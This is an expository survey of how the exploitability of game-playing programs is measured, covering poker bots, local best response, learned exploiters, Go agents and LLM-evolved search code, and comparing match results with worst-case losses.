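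Competition programs differ in many ways, but Johanson made a more controlled comparison by computing 18 strategies with the same algorithm and abstractions of similar size. Each pair played ten million hands. Two of the strategies had almost identical exploitabilities, 282.9 and 282.4 mbb/h, but one beat the other by 24 mbb/h, with a margin of error of about 1. In another pairing, the more exploitable strategy won by 19 mbb/h, although its exploitability was 325 mbb/h and its opponent's was 282.

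The two measures sometimes agree. In the 2012 competition, Slumbot won both events and had the lowest exploitability of the four programs that Johanson measured, at 91 mbb/h. Hyperborean.IRO, with an exploitability of 106 mbb/h, lost only 4 mbb/h to it. But a program's losses depend on which of its mistakes the opponent happens to exploit, and the two rankings did not match exactly. ZBot, with an exploitability of 249 mbb/h, lost slightly more to Slumbot than Littlerock did, with 324 mbb/h.

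### Do real opponents reach the worst case?

A best response to even the least exploitable program of 2010 would win 135 mbb/h, more than two and a half times what a strong professional aims for. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who does not know the complete strategy in advance is unlikely to win that much. The calculation uses the program's exact probability of every action in every information state, which an opponent at the table would have to estimate from the hands it sees.

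The record of Polaris, an earlier program from Alberta, supports this caveat. The 2008 version switched among five strategies, whose exploitabilities ranged from 227 to 264 mbb/h, and narrowly beat a team of human professionals that year. The raw result was not statistically significant, but a later analysis that removed much of the luck also favoured Polaris. The program then played more than 530,000 hands for play money against visitors to a poker website, and Johanson reports that it won an average of 120 mbb/h. These visitors were mostly amateurs, so their losses are weak evidence of what a determined expert could do. But the professionals did not win at a rate close to 227 mbb/h either.

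The caveat does not apply to an opponent who can obtain a copy of the program. Such an opponent can play millions of practice hands against it, as the researchers did when they built their counter-strategies in 2007, so the program's exploitability matters more than it would against an opponent without prior access.

### Overfitting to an abstraction

Most of the poker programs above play approximate equilibrium strategies for an abstraction. A common way to compute such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR plays two strategies against each other many times and, after each iteration, shifts them towards the actions that would have earned more. The average of the strategies from all iterations approaches an equilibrium of the abstraction.

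An equilibrium strategy for an abstraction is safe against every opponent who also plays within the abstraction and so must treat all the hands in a group alike. This class of opponents is far larger than any set of exploiters a researcher could build by hand. The exact calculation determines whether the safety carries over to opponents who can tell hands in the same group apart.

Safety within an abstraction hardly transfers to the full game. Six of the 18 strategies in Johanson's comparison came within about 1 mbb/h of an equilibrium in their own abstractions, but their exploitabilities in the full game were between 282 and 336 mbb/h. A strategy can thus be almost perfectly safe against every opponent in the class it trained on and still lose to an opponent outside it at more than five times the rate a professional aims to win.

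More training can even make the problem worse. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR in two abstractions of equal size and measured exploitability in the full game as training progressed. Exploitability kept falling inside the abstraction, but in the full game it dropped quickly and then slowly rose. In one abstraction it reached a low of 277 mbb/h after about 45 minutes and later climbed to 305, according to Johanson's thesis. In the other it reached 241 within the first hour and climbed to 289. The researchers call this a form of overfitting, in which a strategy keeps improving in the game it is trained on while getting worse in the game it will be used for.

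The rock-paper-scissors agent that trained against a fixed exploiter followed the same pattern, but it had only one training opponent. In the poker experiment, the strategy overfits even though it becomes safer against every opponent in the class.

Most of the weakness came from the limits on the agent's training opponents, not from the agent's own inability to tell the merged hands apart. A method called CFR-BR, which trains against an unrestricted opponent, found strategies in the same two abstractions with exploitabilities of only 93 and 61, although these lost matches to the more exploitable CFR strategies by 17 to 26 mbb/h. CFR trained only against opponents with the same limited view, so its training did not favor these much safer strategies.

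Polaris provides another sign that the exact solution of an abstraction is not the safest strategy for the full game. Its developers trained four of its five strategies with slightly altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning a hand. They wanted more aggressive play, which they expected to earn more from weak opponents but to be more exploitable. To their surprise, all four were slightly less exploitable in the real game than the equilibrium strategies from the same abstractions. In a later test, a 7% bonus for the winner lowered exploitability from 267 to 261. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the abstraction's errors, but they do not test this.

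Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable strategies in hold'em with each of the four methods they tried for grouping hands, although the gains shrank as the abstractions grew. Researchers had worried that the opposite might happen, because earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where a finer abstraction produced a much more exploitable strategy. The hold'em result is what one would expect if transfer improves as the training opponents become more like the unrestricted ones.

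In 2012 Johanson and colleagues tried an abstraction that merged hands only in the last of the four betting rounds. Even with CFR-BR and about two terabytes of memory, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 26.6 mbb/h, and they concluded that the approach would not reach their target of 1 mbb/h at the sizes they could handle. In 2015 the group essentially solved two-player limit hold'em by working on the full game, which took about 900 processor-years. Because they used no abstraction, no opponent was outside the training class.

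### Search algorithms written by a language model

Exact exploitability is still useful for checking whether success in matches generalizes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, uses it in three small games because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

In this study, the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly rewrites the code of game-playing programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the versions that do well in matches. The programs choose their moves by tree search, simulating many possible continuations of the game. One part of the code, the search mechanism, selects which continuations to explore and is the same for every game. The other part uses knowledge about a particular game to propose promising moves, estimate who is ahead and, in games with hidden information, estimate what the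 opponent holds.

The researchers evolved these programs on 50 games. In each game, the candidates faced a fixed opponent until they stopped improving or had almost nothing left to gain. The best candidate then became the next opponent. The researchers did not use exploitability to select programs, so it could serve as an independent test afterwards.

A search program works out each move during play, so it has no stored strategy to measure. The researchers therefore ran the search 20 times in every information state, averaged the results into a table of action probabilities, and computed an exact best response to that table. They did this for Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a version of Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player. The results below are for 1,000 simulations per move.

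| Exploitability | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard tree search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search mechanism | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| … with evolved move suggestions and value estimates | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| … and with evolved guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR after 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

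The search mechanism carried over best. In Leduc hold'em it reduced exploitability by 37% compared with standard tree search, and it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than the standard method was with 1,000. In Liar's Dice the improvement was clear at 100 simulations but had almost disappeared at 1,000.

The evolved guesses about hidden information did not carry over. Adding them raised exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc hold'em and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice. Both increases are uncertain because results varied a lot between evolutionary runs. Averaged over all settings, the guesses raised exploitability by 0.059 in Leduc hold'em and 0.021 in Liar's Dice and lowered it by 0.008 in Kuhn poker. The safest conclusion is that the guesses gave no useful protection, though it is unclear whether they did serious harm.

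According to the researchers, this happens because the guesses rely on how the training opponents behaved. If those opponents usually bet with strong cards, for example, a program can profit by assuming that a bet means strong cards. A best response can exploit that assumption by betting with weak cards. The move suggestions and value estimates may have a similar problem. In Leduc hold'em at 100 simulations, results varied far more between runs for standard search with all the evolved knowledge than for the evolved search mechanism alone. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that had overfitted to the training opponents, even though the procedure kept replacing those opponents with stronger ones.

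As in the 2010 poker competition, success in matches was a poor guide to the worst case. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* rates the evolved search mechanism above all 15 established search methods it was compared with, both on the 50 training games and on 19 games not used in the evolution. Yet in Leduc hold'em its exploitability is still about ten times that of CFR after only 100 iterations. Part of the reason is that tree search tends to settle on a single action as the number of simulations grows, while a safe poker strategy has to randomise. The tournament opponents were also all tree-search methods, and none was a best response to the evolved mechanism.

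The researchers estimated that their exact calculation is practical for games with up to about 100,000 information states. Johanson and colleagues could handle a far larger game because their method uses the structure of poker and the strategies they tested were fixed in advance. Neither approach extends to full no-limit hold'em, where researchers have to rely on approximate exploiters such as local best response.

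## No-limit hold'em: a program that beats one form of an exploiter and loses to another

In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of chips up to the whole stack. Lisý and Bowling built an approximate exploiter for this game, called local best response, or LBR. It won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of the four competition programs they tested. It lost heavily to a fifth program, known as "full cards", but won 2,403 mbb/h from it when allowed to use more bet sizes. Several research groups have since reported that their programs beat LBR, but the full-cards result shows that a program that beats LBR may still lose to it when LBR can use more bet sizes.

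### How local best response chooses an action

LBR can look up the program's strategy but cannot see its cards. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, LBR updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It looks up how probable that action was with each pair, multiplies the pair's probability by this number, and rescales the results to add up to one. There are only 1,326 possible pairs, so LBR can do this exactly, without merging any of them.

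When its own turn comes, LBR compares calling with each bet on a fixed list. It looks one action ahead, to see how often the program would fold to the bet and which hands it would continue with. After that it assumes that both players check or call until the end. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the number of chips needed to call, and $w$ LBR's chance of winning at the showdown. Calling is then worth

$$wP-(1-w)c.$$

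Let $f$ be the probability that the program folds to a further bet of $b$ chips, and $w'$ LBR's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Betting is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

Folding is worth zero. LBR takes the action with the highest value and folds if no other action is worth more than that.

Suppose the pot is 10 chips in the last betting round and the program has just checked. For simplicity, assume it has a strong, medium or weak hand, each equally likely before the check. It checks 20% of its strong hands, 80% of its medium ones and all of its weak ones, so after the check the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. LBR's hand beats only the weak one, so checking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 chips to LBR.

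LBR also evaluates a bet of 10. The program would fold all its weak hands, three quarters of its medium ones and none of its strong ones, so it folds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Every hand that calls beats LBR, which makes the bet worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 chips. Going all in for 40 would make the program fold its remaining medium hands too, but it is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 chips, so LBR bets 10.

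### Why more options can make LBR weaker

LBR is greedy because it looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling show this with a player who always calls. The best response to this player waits until all the cards are out, then goes all in if it is more likely to win than to lose. It does so in half of all hands and wins three quarters of those, for an average profit of a quarter of the stack per hand. That is 50 big blinds with the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds per player.

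LBR wins only 34 if it may bet in every round, because it goes all in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, and later cards often favor its opponent. It wins 49 when it must call in the first two rounds, and the full 50 when it waits until the last round to bet.

Against a program that can fold, LBR's greedy choices can also make it win less when it is allowed more bets. Suppose that one more betting round follows the decision above, and that the program plays it so badly that checking now is really worth 8 chips. LBR still values the check at 5, because its calculation assumes no further betting. It bets 10, and the program usually folds before it can make its bigger mistakes. If the researchers don't let LBR bet this early, it checks and may go on to collect the 8. An exact best response never does worse with an extra option, because it can ignore any option that doesn't help.

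LBR does not always do well against very weak players either. Timbers and colleagues found that, in a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions, LBR won about 65% of what a best response would win from a player who acts at random.

### The competition programs

The table shows what LBR won in mbb/h over 100,000 hands per entry, with margins of error between 37 and 152. A negative number means LBR lost. Hyperborean is the 2014 version, and Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. The "56 sizes" are all-in and 55 multiples of the pot, from 0.05 to about 95. Where LBR acts only in the last two of the four rounds, it checks or calls in the first two.

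| What LBR may do | Hyperborean | Slumbot | Act1 | full cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call or 56 sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call or 56 sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Slumbot loses 522, 763, 3,763 or 4,020 mbb/h, depending on LBR's settings. Each figure is a lower bound on the same exploitability, so only the highest matters. Slumbot can lose about 4,000 mbb/h, more than five times what it would lose by folding every hand. Running LBR only with 56 bet sizes in all rounds, which sounds like the most thorough test, would have found less than a fifth of this loss.

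Act1 looks less exploitable than Slumbot, with a highest lower bound of 3,302 mbb/h, although Slumbot narrowly beat it in the competition. Moravčík and colleagues cite the pair, with a gap of 1,300 mbb/h as measured by LBR, as evidence that match results are a poor guide to exploitability in no-limit hold'em too. But because 3,302 is only a lower bound, Act1 could in fact be more exploitable than Slumbot. Which program looks worse also depends on LBR's settings. With 56 bet sizes in all rounds, LBR wins more than three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. The tests show that both programs are very exploitable, but not which is less so.

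All these programs include only some bet sizes in their abstractions. When an opponent bets any other amount, the program translates it, responding as if it were one of the included sizes. Schmid attributes the large losses of abstraction-based programs to translation, but Lisý and Bowling find that merging hands causes more of the losses. LBR won 4,789 from Hyperborean using only bets from that program's own abstraction, which need no translation, and it won no more than that with the 56 sizes. Schmid's explanation fits the full-cards program much better.

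### The full-cards program

The full-cards program merges no hands. To make that feasible, the researchers gave it only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot, go all in) and a smaller stack of 100 big blinds. Moravčík and colleagues report that the strategy still takes almost two terabytes of memory and took about 14 processor-years to compute.

The program is close to safe against opponents who use only the same four actions. A full best response limited to those actions wins 90 mbb/h, which is the most any such opponent can win on average. LBR with the same actions fails to exploit this weakness and loses 536 mbb/h.

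Lisý and Bowling then gave LBR the 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, and it won 2,403 against the same program that had just beaten it. That is more than three times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. LBR still won 1,849 when limited to fold, call, the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

A made-up example shows how translation can lose so much. Suppose the program folds half of its hands to a pot-sized bet. An opponent who bets the pot with a worthless hand wins one pot half the time and loses one pot otherwise, so the bluff breaks even on average. If the opponent instead bets 60% of the pot and the program translates this into a pot-sized bet, it still folds half of its hands. The bluff now loses only 0.6 pots when it fails, so it earns 0.2 pots on average. The program can also translate a very large bet into a smaller one, in which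 case it calls too often and loses too much to strong hands. A softer form of translation, which chooses at random between known bet sizes, reduced LBR's winnings only to 1,981.

LBR with four actions never made a bet that the program had to translate, so it stayed in the part of the game that the program had solved and did not reach the weakness outside it. An exploiter tests only the situations it reaches. A loss can therefore mean that the program plays well in those situations or that the exploiter plays badly in them, and both were true here. A better search with the same four actions could have turned the loss of 536 into a gain of 90, but no search limited to those actions could have produced the gain of 2,403.

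The program was safe only against the class of opponents it was computed for, like the limit programs that were almost perfectly safe only inside their card abstractions.

### DeepStack, ReBeL and other programs that beat LBR

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues presented in 2017, uses the exact amount its opponent has bet instead of translating it. At each decision, it solves a small part of the game, starting from the current cards and bets, and uses a neural network to estimate what happens beyond that part. It considers only a few sizes for its own bets. In a study with 33 professional players, it won 486 mbb/h after a correction for luck.

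LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting the researchers tried:

- 428 mbb/h when it could only fold or call
- 383 with the four actions in the last two rounds
- 775 with the 56 sizes in the last two rounds
- 602 with the 56 sizes in the second round and only fold or call afterwards

They added the last setting because DeepStack depends most on its neural networks in the second round. They also varied the bets DeepStack itself could make, and LBR still lost by more than 400. They conclude that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless, but suggest that finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search than the one that exposed flaws in the older programs.

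The LBR tests of DeepStack include the bet sizes that defeated the full-cards program, so DeepStack evidently lacks that weakness, at least in a form that LBR can use. The tests don't establish an upper limit on what another exploiter could win. DeepStack's developers prove a bound on their method's exploitability, but they say it no longer holds when the search considers only a few bet sizes, as it did in the version that played.

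The evidence from LBR is weaker for ReBeL, a program that learns by self-play and searches during both training and play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) reports that ReBeL beat LBR by 881 mbb/h. LBR had to call in the first two rounds and could then only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. The full-cards program also beat LBR under these restrictions, but lost to it by 2,403 mbb/h when LBR could use other bet sizes. ReBeL's win therefore doesn't show that it would be safe against other bet sizes.

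ReBeL is probably not such a program, because it adds an unfamiliar bet to its search instead of translating it. But this inference is based on ReBeL's design, and this test did not check it. Brown and colleagues have better evidence about exploitability from smaller games where they could measure it, including four versions of Liar's Dice. They base their claim of superhuman play on matches, including one in which ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/h over 7,500 hands.

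Once LBR fails to win, the size of its loss is no guide to the worst case, so the 881 should not be read as a better result than DeepStack's 383 in the same setting. LBR could have limited its loss to 750 by folding every hand. It lost more than that because it played badly, probably because it assumes that nobody will bet again and the program keeps betting.

*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning against LBR, which lost 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. The paper grants that this does not prove the agent flawless, but says it demonstrates that the agent "seeks to compute and play a low-exploitability strategy". An exploiter's failure to beat the agent cannot demonstrate that. The paper also proposes a second test, in which a new agent trains against the finished program to find its weaknesses, but it reports only the LBR result for the reinforcement-learning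 agent.

A different choice of settings can turn LBR's loss into a win. Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, trained a policy for no-limit hold'em with the four usual actions. It beat LBR when LBR could use all four, but lost when LBR could only fold or call. LBR's result against what appears to be this policy reportedly rose from −867 to 46. A positive result, even one as small as 46, proves that the policy is exploitable, but a negative result leaves open whether it is. Timbers and colleagues have seen the same pattern and call it counter-intuitive, since LBR with four actions could make all the same choices as LBR with two. Greedy early bets by LBR would explain the pattern.

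In small games, researchers can check directly how much LBR misses. Milec and colleagues ran it in Leduc hold'em against strategies computed with CFR. After only 34 iterations of CFR, LBR could no longer win anything, and it did worse as the iterations continued. Such strategies are still exploitable, as the tests of evolved search programs showed for CFR's strategy after 100 iterations. Milec and colleagues' own exploiter performed much like LBR when it looked only a little way ahead and better when it looked further. But looking further can also make the results worse, because the exploiter may take advantage of an early mistake and miss a much bigger one later.

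### How researchers test no-limit programs in 2026

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) still uses LBR to test a policy, which was trained by self-play for four days. The policy learns its own bet sizes instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it doesn't need translation. Over 900,000 hands against a recent version of Slumbot, it finished 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h ahead, effectively a draw. LBR lost 1,623 mbb/h to the new policy, more than twice what LBR would have lost by folding every hand.

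LBR had won 4,020 mbb/h from the 2016 version of Slumbot. If the later version has similar weaknesses, LBR's results against the new policy and Slumbot differ by more than 5,600 mbb/h, even though the two programs draw with each other. This is decent evidence that the new policy lacks Slumbot's particular faults, though not that it is safe. Kubíček and colleagues claim only that it is on a par with Slumbot.

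Other recent work tests programs in matches against one strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) provides a public interface through which researchers' programs can play GTO Wizard AI, a commercial agent that approximates equilibrium play. To correct for luck, the benchmark uses AIVAT, which adjusts each result for the estimated effect of the cards and of the known player's random choices without changing the expected average. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands.

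Provost and colleagues report that GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/h over 150,000 hands in 2022. That is a huge margin for a match, but LBR won about twenty times as much per hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot. As in the limit competition, a near-equilibrium opponent, here GTO Wizard AI, exposed only a small part of the program's weakness.

The benchmark paper distinguishes actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent from actions that are correct in themselves but chosen too often or too rarely. It acknowledges that the benchmark detects only the first kind of mistake, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents.

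The omission matters for the language models tested on the benchmark in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb/h over 5,000 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 1,362. GPT-5.3's result is about as good as Slumbot's, although the two tests were years apart and GTO Wizard AI may have changed in between. But Provost and colleagues observe that when GPT-5.3 faces an opening bet, it re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost all the others it plays. An opponent who noticed this could fold to every re-raise unless they had a strong hand. The researchers think the language models are likely to be highly exploitable because the models randomise too little, but they have not measured how exploitable the models are. They list opponent modelling, which would let the benchmark test for this, as future work.

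Cost is one reason researchers settle for such tests. *PokerSkill* (2026), which presents a way for language models to play poker without further training, uses GTO Wizard AI as its only opponent. According to the paper, no other public opponent comes with AIVAT, and testing without it would take about thirty times as many hands (a higher estimate than Provost and colleagues'). Even with AIVAT, the experiments cost more than $2,500.

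Running LBR on a language model would cost far more. LBR has to compute what the program would do with every hand it could hold, so testing a single bet size can take up to 1,327 times as much computation as ordinary play. *PokerSkill* puts the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 at about seven cents per hand. With LBR, that could rise to $93 per hand, so a test of 5,000 hands could cost more than $460,000.

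## Exploiters that learn: what they find and what they overlook

LBR values a bet by rules written for poker, which limits how far ahead it looks and ties it to one game. Timbers and colleagues replaced these rules with a neural network that learns, through repeated play, how to beat one particular agent. Their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, works in a wide range of two-player zero-sum games, and other groups use simpler learning exploiters for the same purpose. However, a learning exploiter can fail because its training stalled early, which can make an exploitable agent look robust.

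### Freezing the agent

When two agents learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. If researchers freeze one of them, its choices become chance events with fixed probabilities, like the shuffling of a deck. Suppose the frozen agent in Kuhn poker bets every king and half of its jacks. When the other player holds the queen, two thirds of the frozen agent's bets come with a king, and that proportion stays fixed.

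The other player now has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, which is to find the policy with the highest average reward in an environment that doesn't change. The optimal policy is a best response, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train an exploiter. This is also easier than finding an equilibrium, because the opponent's policy is fixed and the exploiter doesn't need to randomise.

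Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, used this approach in flop hold'em, a poker variant that ends after the second betting round. Their exploiter learned to predict the eventual payoff of each action by playing against the frozen agent. The researchers trained it for twelve hours on six processors for each version of the agent, then measured its winnings over a million further hands to within about 5 mbb/h. Several exploiters trained separately won similar amounts, which makes it less likely that one unlucky training run distorted the result. But exploiters of the same design can miss the same weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't show that they came close to a best response.

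### How ISMCTS-BR searches and learns

ISMCTS-BR combines learning with a search before every move. The name stands for information-set Monte Carlo tree search, applied to finding a best response. The search simulates many continuations of the game, each in three steps:

1. The exploiter draws a possible hidden state, such as the agent's cards, from the exact posterior, the probabilities that LBR also computes with Bayes' rule.
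2. It plays forward from that state. On its own turns, it favours actions that have done well so far, that its network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. On the agent's turns, it samples an action from the agent's strategy.
3. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the payoff. If the game ends first, the search uses the actual result. Either way, it updates the average payoff of each action along the path.

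The exploiter then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each action. It keeps these statistics separately for each information state, so it can't act as if it knew the agent's real cards.

The network learns from the finished games. It produces an estimate $v$ of the payoff and a probability $p(a)$ for each action $a$. If the game ended with payoff $z$ and the search tried action $a$ with frequency $\pi(a)$, training reduces

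$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The estimate thus moves towards the real result, and the probabilities move towards the choices of the search. A better network improves the next search, which in turn gives the network better examples.

The exact posterior over hidden states matters because standard information-set tree search doesn't sample from it, and so may never reach a best response however long it runs. For example, if the agent bets only with strong hands, a search that sampled a weak hand for half of those bets would call far too often.

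The exploiter needs the agent's action probabilities to compute the posterior and simulate the agent's moves. If the agent returns only actions, researchers can estimate these probabilities by querying it repeatedly or training a second network to imitate it. A poor imitation makes the exploiter weaker, but the lower bound remains valid because the exploiter's winnings still come from games against the real agent. The method also has to list every hidden state the agent could be in, which is easy with 1,326 poker hands but impossible in some other games.

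### Comparison with exact values

In small games, Timbers and colleagues compared the exploiter's winnings with what an exact best response would win. Against a player who acts at random, the exploiter won 95% to 98% of the maximum in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. Against strategies from ten iterations of CFR+, a faster version of CFR, it won 94.9% to 99.9% of the maximum in Goofspiel and on small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard.

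The next table compares it with LBR in limit hold'em. The numbers are in mbb/h and summed over both seats, so they are twice the exploitabilities given earlier for the same players.

| The agent | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR does slightly better than ISMCTS-BR against a player who always calls, because it assumes that nobody will bet again, and this player never does. Against random play, where planning several actions ahead helps, ISMCTS-BR wins 40% more than LBR. In no-limit hold'em with four actions, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a player who calls or raises with equal probability, while the best reported LBR result was 24.4.

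Some of the exploiter's results depended on details of its implementation. In the 2020 version of the paper, an earlier implementation won 1,610 from the player who always calls, while the later one won 2,270 from the same player. Even the later version won only 89% of the maximum from a limit player who always raises, which is about the simplest strategy one could test.

ISMCTS-BR was less thorough against Slumbot, a strong poker program. Timbers and colleagues ran it on a reproduction of the 2016 version that used data files and settings from Slumbot's author, and it won 1,259 mbb/h with the four usual actions. LBR won less than that from the original when it could act freely in all rounds, but its best result, with the same four actions, was 4,020 mbb/h. ISMCTS-BR could have made the same moves, so if the reproduction is faithful, it missed more than two thirds of what an opponent could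 win from Slumbot.

Learning an exploiter is also slow. In Leduc hold'em it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, and Timbers and colleagues see little reason to use it where an exact calculation is feasible. That is now the case for more games than in 2020, because Rudolph and colleagues have released exact calculations for five large ones.

### A failed search in Go

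Exploitability cannot be calculated exactly in Go. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents with AlphaZero's method, which learns by self-play and searches before every move. One agent, called MSE, learned to judge positions by predicting the final result, while the other, TD25, learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. TD25 was the stronger player and won about 77% of the games between them.

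Exploiters trained from scratch won about 20% of their games against MSE and 40% against TD25. The researchers then trained the exploiter with a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with only one simulation per move, which makes AlphaZero much weaker, and increasing to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. The exploiter's success rate rose to about 90%.

If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and both sides play each colour equally often, win rates of 20% and 40% are average payoffs of −0.6 and −0.2. Both are negative, so the exploiters trained from scratch gave no evidence that the agents were exploitable. A win rate of 90% is an average payoff of 0.8, so exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. MSE would have seemed robust after the first experiment alone, because an exploiter built specifically to beat it lost four games out of five.

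Timbers and colleagues infer from the 20% and 40% that MSE is less exploitable than TD25, even though MSE loses to TD25 in direct matches. However, the curriculum shows how far both numbers were from the worst case. They are better evidence of how hard each agent was for this learner to beat than of how much each could lose.

The curriculum probably helped because it gave the exploiter some wins to learn from. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so an exploiter that loses every game can't learn from the results which moves were better. If an untrained exploiter wins one game in a million, it has only about a 10% chance of winning even once in 100,000 training games. It wins more often against a weakened agent, and what it learns there may still work when the agent becomes a little stronger. The problem is milder in poker, where even a bad player wins some hands.

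Timbers and colleagues had met this problem in chess, where they trained an exploiter against an AlphaZero agent frozen at different stages of its training. The exploiter learned to beat the agent frozen after 50,000 training steps, but not the versions frozen after 100,000 or more. They suspected that it never found a first win against the later versions. Those versions may have been harder to exploit, but the experiment cannot distinguish that from the exploiter failing to learn.

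The kind of weakness an exploiter finds also matters. In the Go experiments of the 2020 paper, the exploiter took advantage of how AlphaZero handled the end of the game. It kept playing until the board was almost full, and when both players passed, it won under the computer rules. Until then, AlphaZero had estimated a high chance of winning. Human players would have removed the stones that could not survive and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. The exploit is valid under the rules AlphaZero was trained on, but it matters less to someone who wants the agent to play people.

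### A check for failed searches

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use a simple check to detect some failed searches for a best response. A copy of the agent is a legal opponent, so a best response must earn at least as much from each seat as the copy would. If the trained exploiter earns less, the search failed. In Go, a copy of the agent wins half its games on average over both colours, so the exploiters that won 20% and 40% both fail this check. An exploiter that passes may still be far from a best response, as the Slumbot result suggests.

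Holeček and Lisý trained agents for Battleship on a 5×5 board and for Goofspiel with 13 cards, both too large for exact calculation. For each agent they tested, they trained ten exploiters per seat with PPO and used the result of the most successful one. In Battleship, the least exploitable kind of agent lost 0.817, summed over the two seats. Averaging the ten exploiters instead gives 0.612. In Goofspiel, the best exploiters give 0.168 and the average is 0.093. A test with a single exploiter could therefore easily have missed about a quarter of the weakness that ten exploiters found in Battleship, and almost half in Goofspiel.

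When the researchers averaged over exploiters, the check flagged one result, for two of the ten training runs of the best Goofspiel agent. It flagged none when they counted only the best exploiter. They call their values lower bounds for a fixed training budget and warn against comparing them with results from other budgets. Even with equal budgets, an agent can score better because it is harder to learn against rather than because its worst possible loss is smaller. This may have happened with the two Go agents.

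The same ambiguity arises when researchers track an agent's progress by training exploiters against successive versions of it. If an exploiter earns less from a later version, the agent may have lost some weaknesses or may only have become harder to learn against. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this method for Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate exploiter for each seat, and rightly calls the scores lower bounds on how exploitable the agent is.

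### How hard an agent is to exploit

Being hard to learn against is valuable in itself for some purposes. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies for Leduc hold'em that do nearly the same in the worst case. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from seven iterations of CFR+ and has an exploitability of 1.01.

Against the player who always folds, an exploiter only has to discover that betting wins the pot, which it can learn with any card. The CFR+ strategy responds differently to different cards and bets, so the exploiter needs considerably more training to reach a similar score. The final score alone doesn't show this difference, which could matter a great deal against opponents who get only a few games to learn.

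However, the amount of training required also depends on the learner. The Go agents were hard to exploit for a learner that started from scratch, but much easier for one that began with weakened versions of them. An estimate of difficulty is therefore informative only if real opponents are unlikely to have a better way of learning. Timbers and colleagues add that its usefulness also depends on how freely opponents can probe the agent.

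### Scoring a strategy against a chosen learner

Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, had already proposed a way to measure how hard a weakness is to find. They were dissatisfied with exploitability because it ignores this. They also cite an experiment by Kevin Waugh in Leduc hold'em, where exploitability correlated only weakly with tournament rank (0.15 when ranking by total winnings and 0.30 in a run-off).

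They propose choosing a response function $f$, a rule that produces an opponent for each strategy $\sigma$. The strategy's score is its average payoff $u$ against that opponent:

$$v_f(\sigma)=u(\sigma,f(\sigma)).$$

The score is an ordinary match result if $f$ always returns the same opponent, and the strategy's worst-case payoff if $f$ returns an exact best response. Between these extremes, $f$ can be a learner that gets a limited number of practice games against $\sigma$.

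Davis and colleagues prove their main results for pretty-good responses, which are rules whose reply to the agent's actual strategy does at least as well against it as their reply to any other strategy would. One example is a best response computed within an abstraction. For such a rule, $v_f(\sigma)$ is a guarantee against every opponent who uses the rule, even one who misjudges the agent's strategy, because replying to the wrong strategy never hurts the agent more than replying to the right one.

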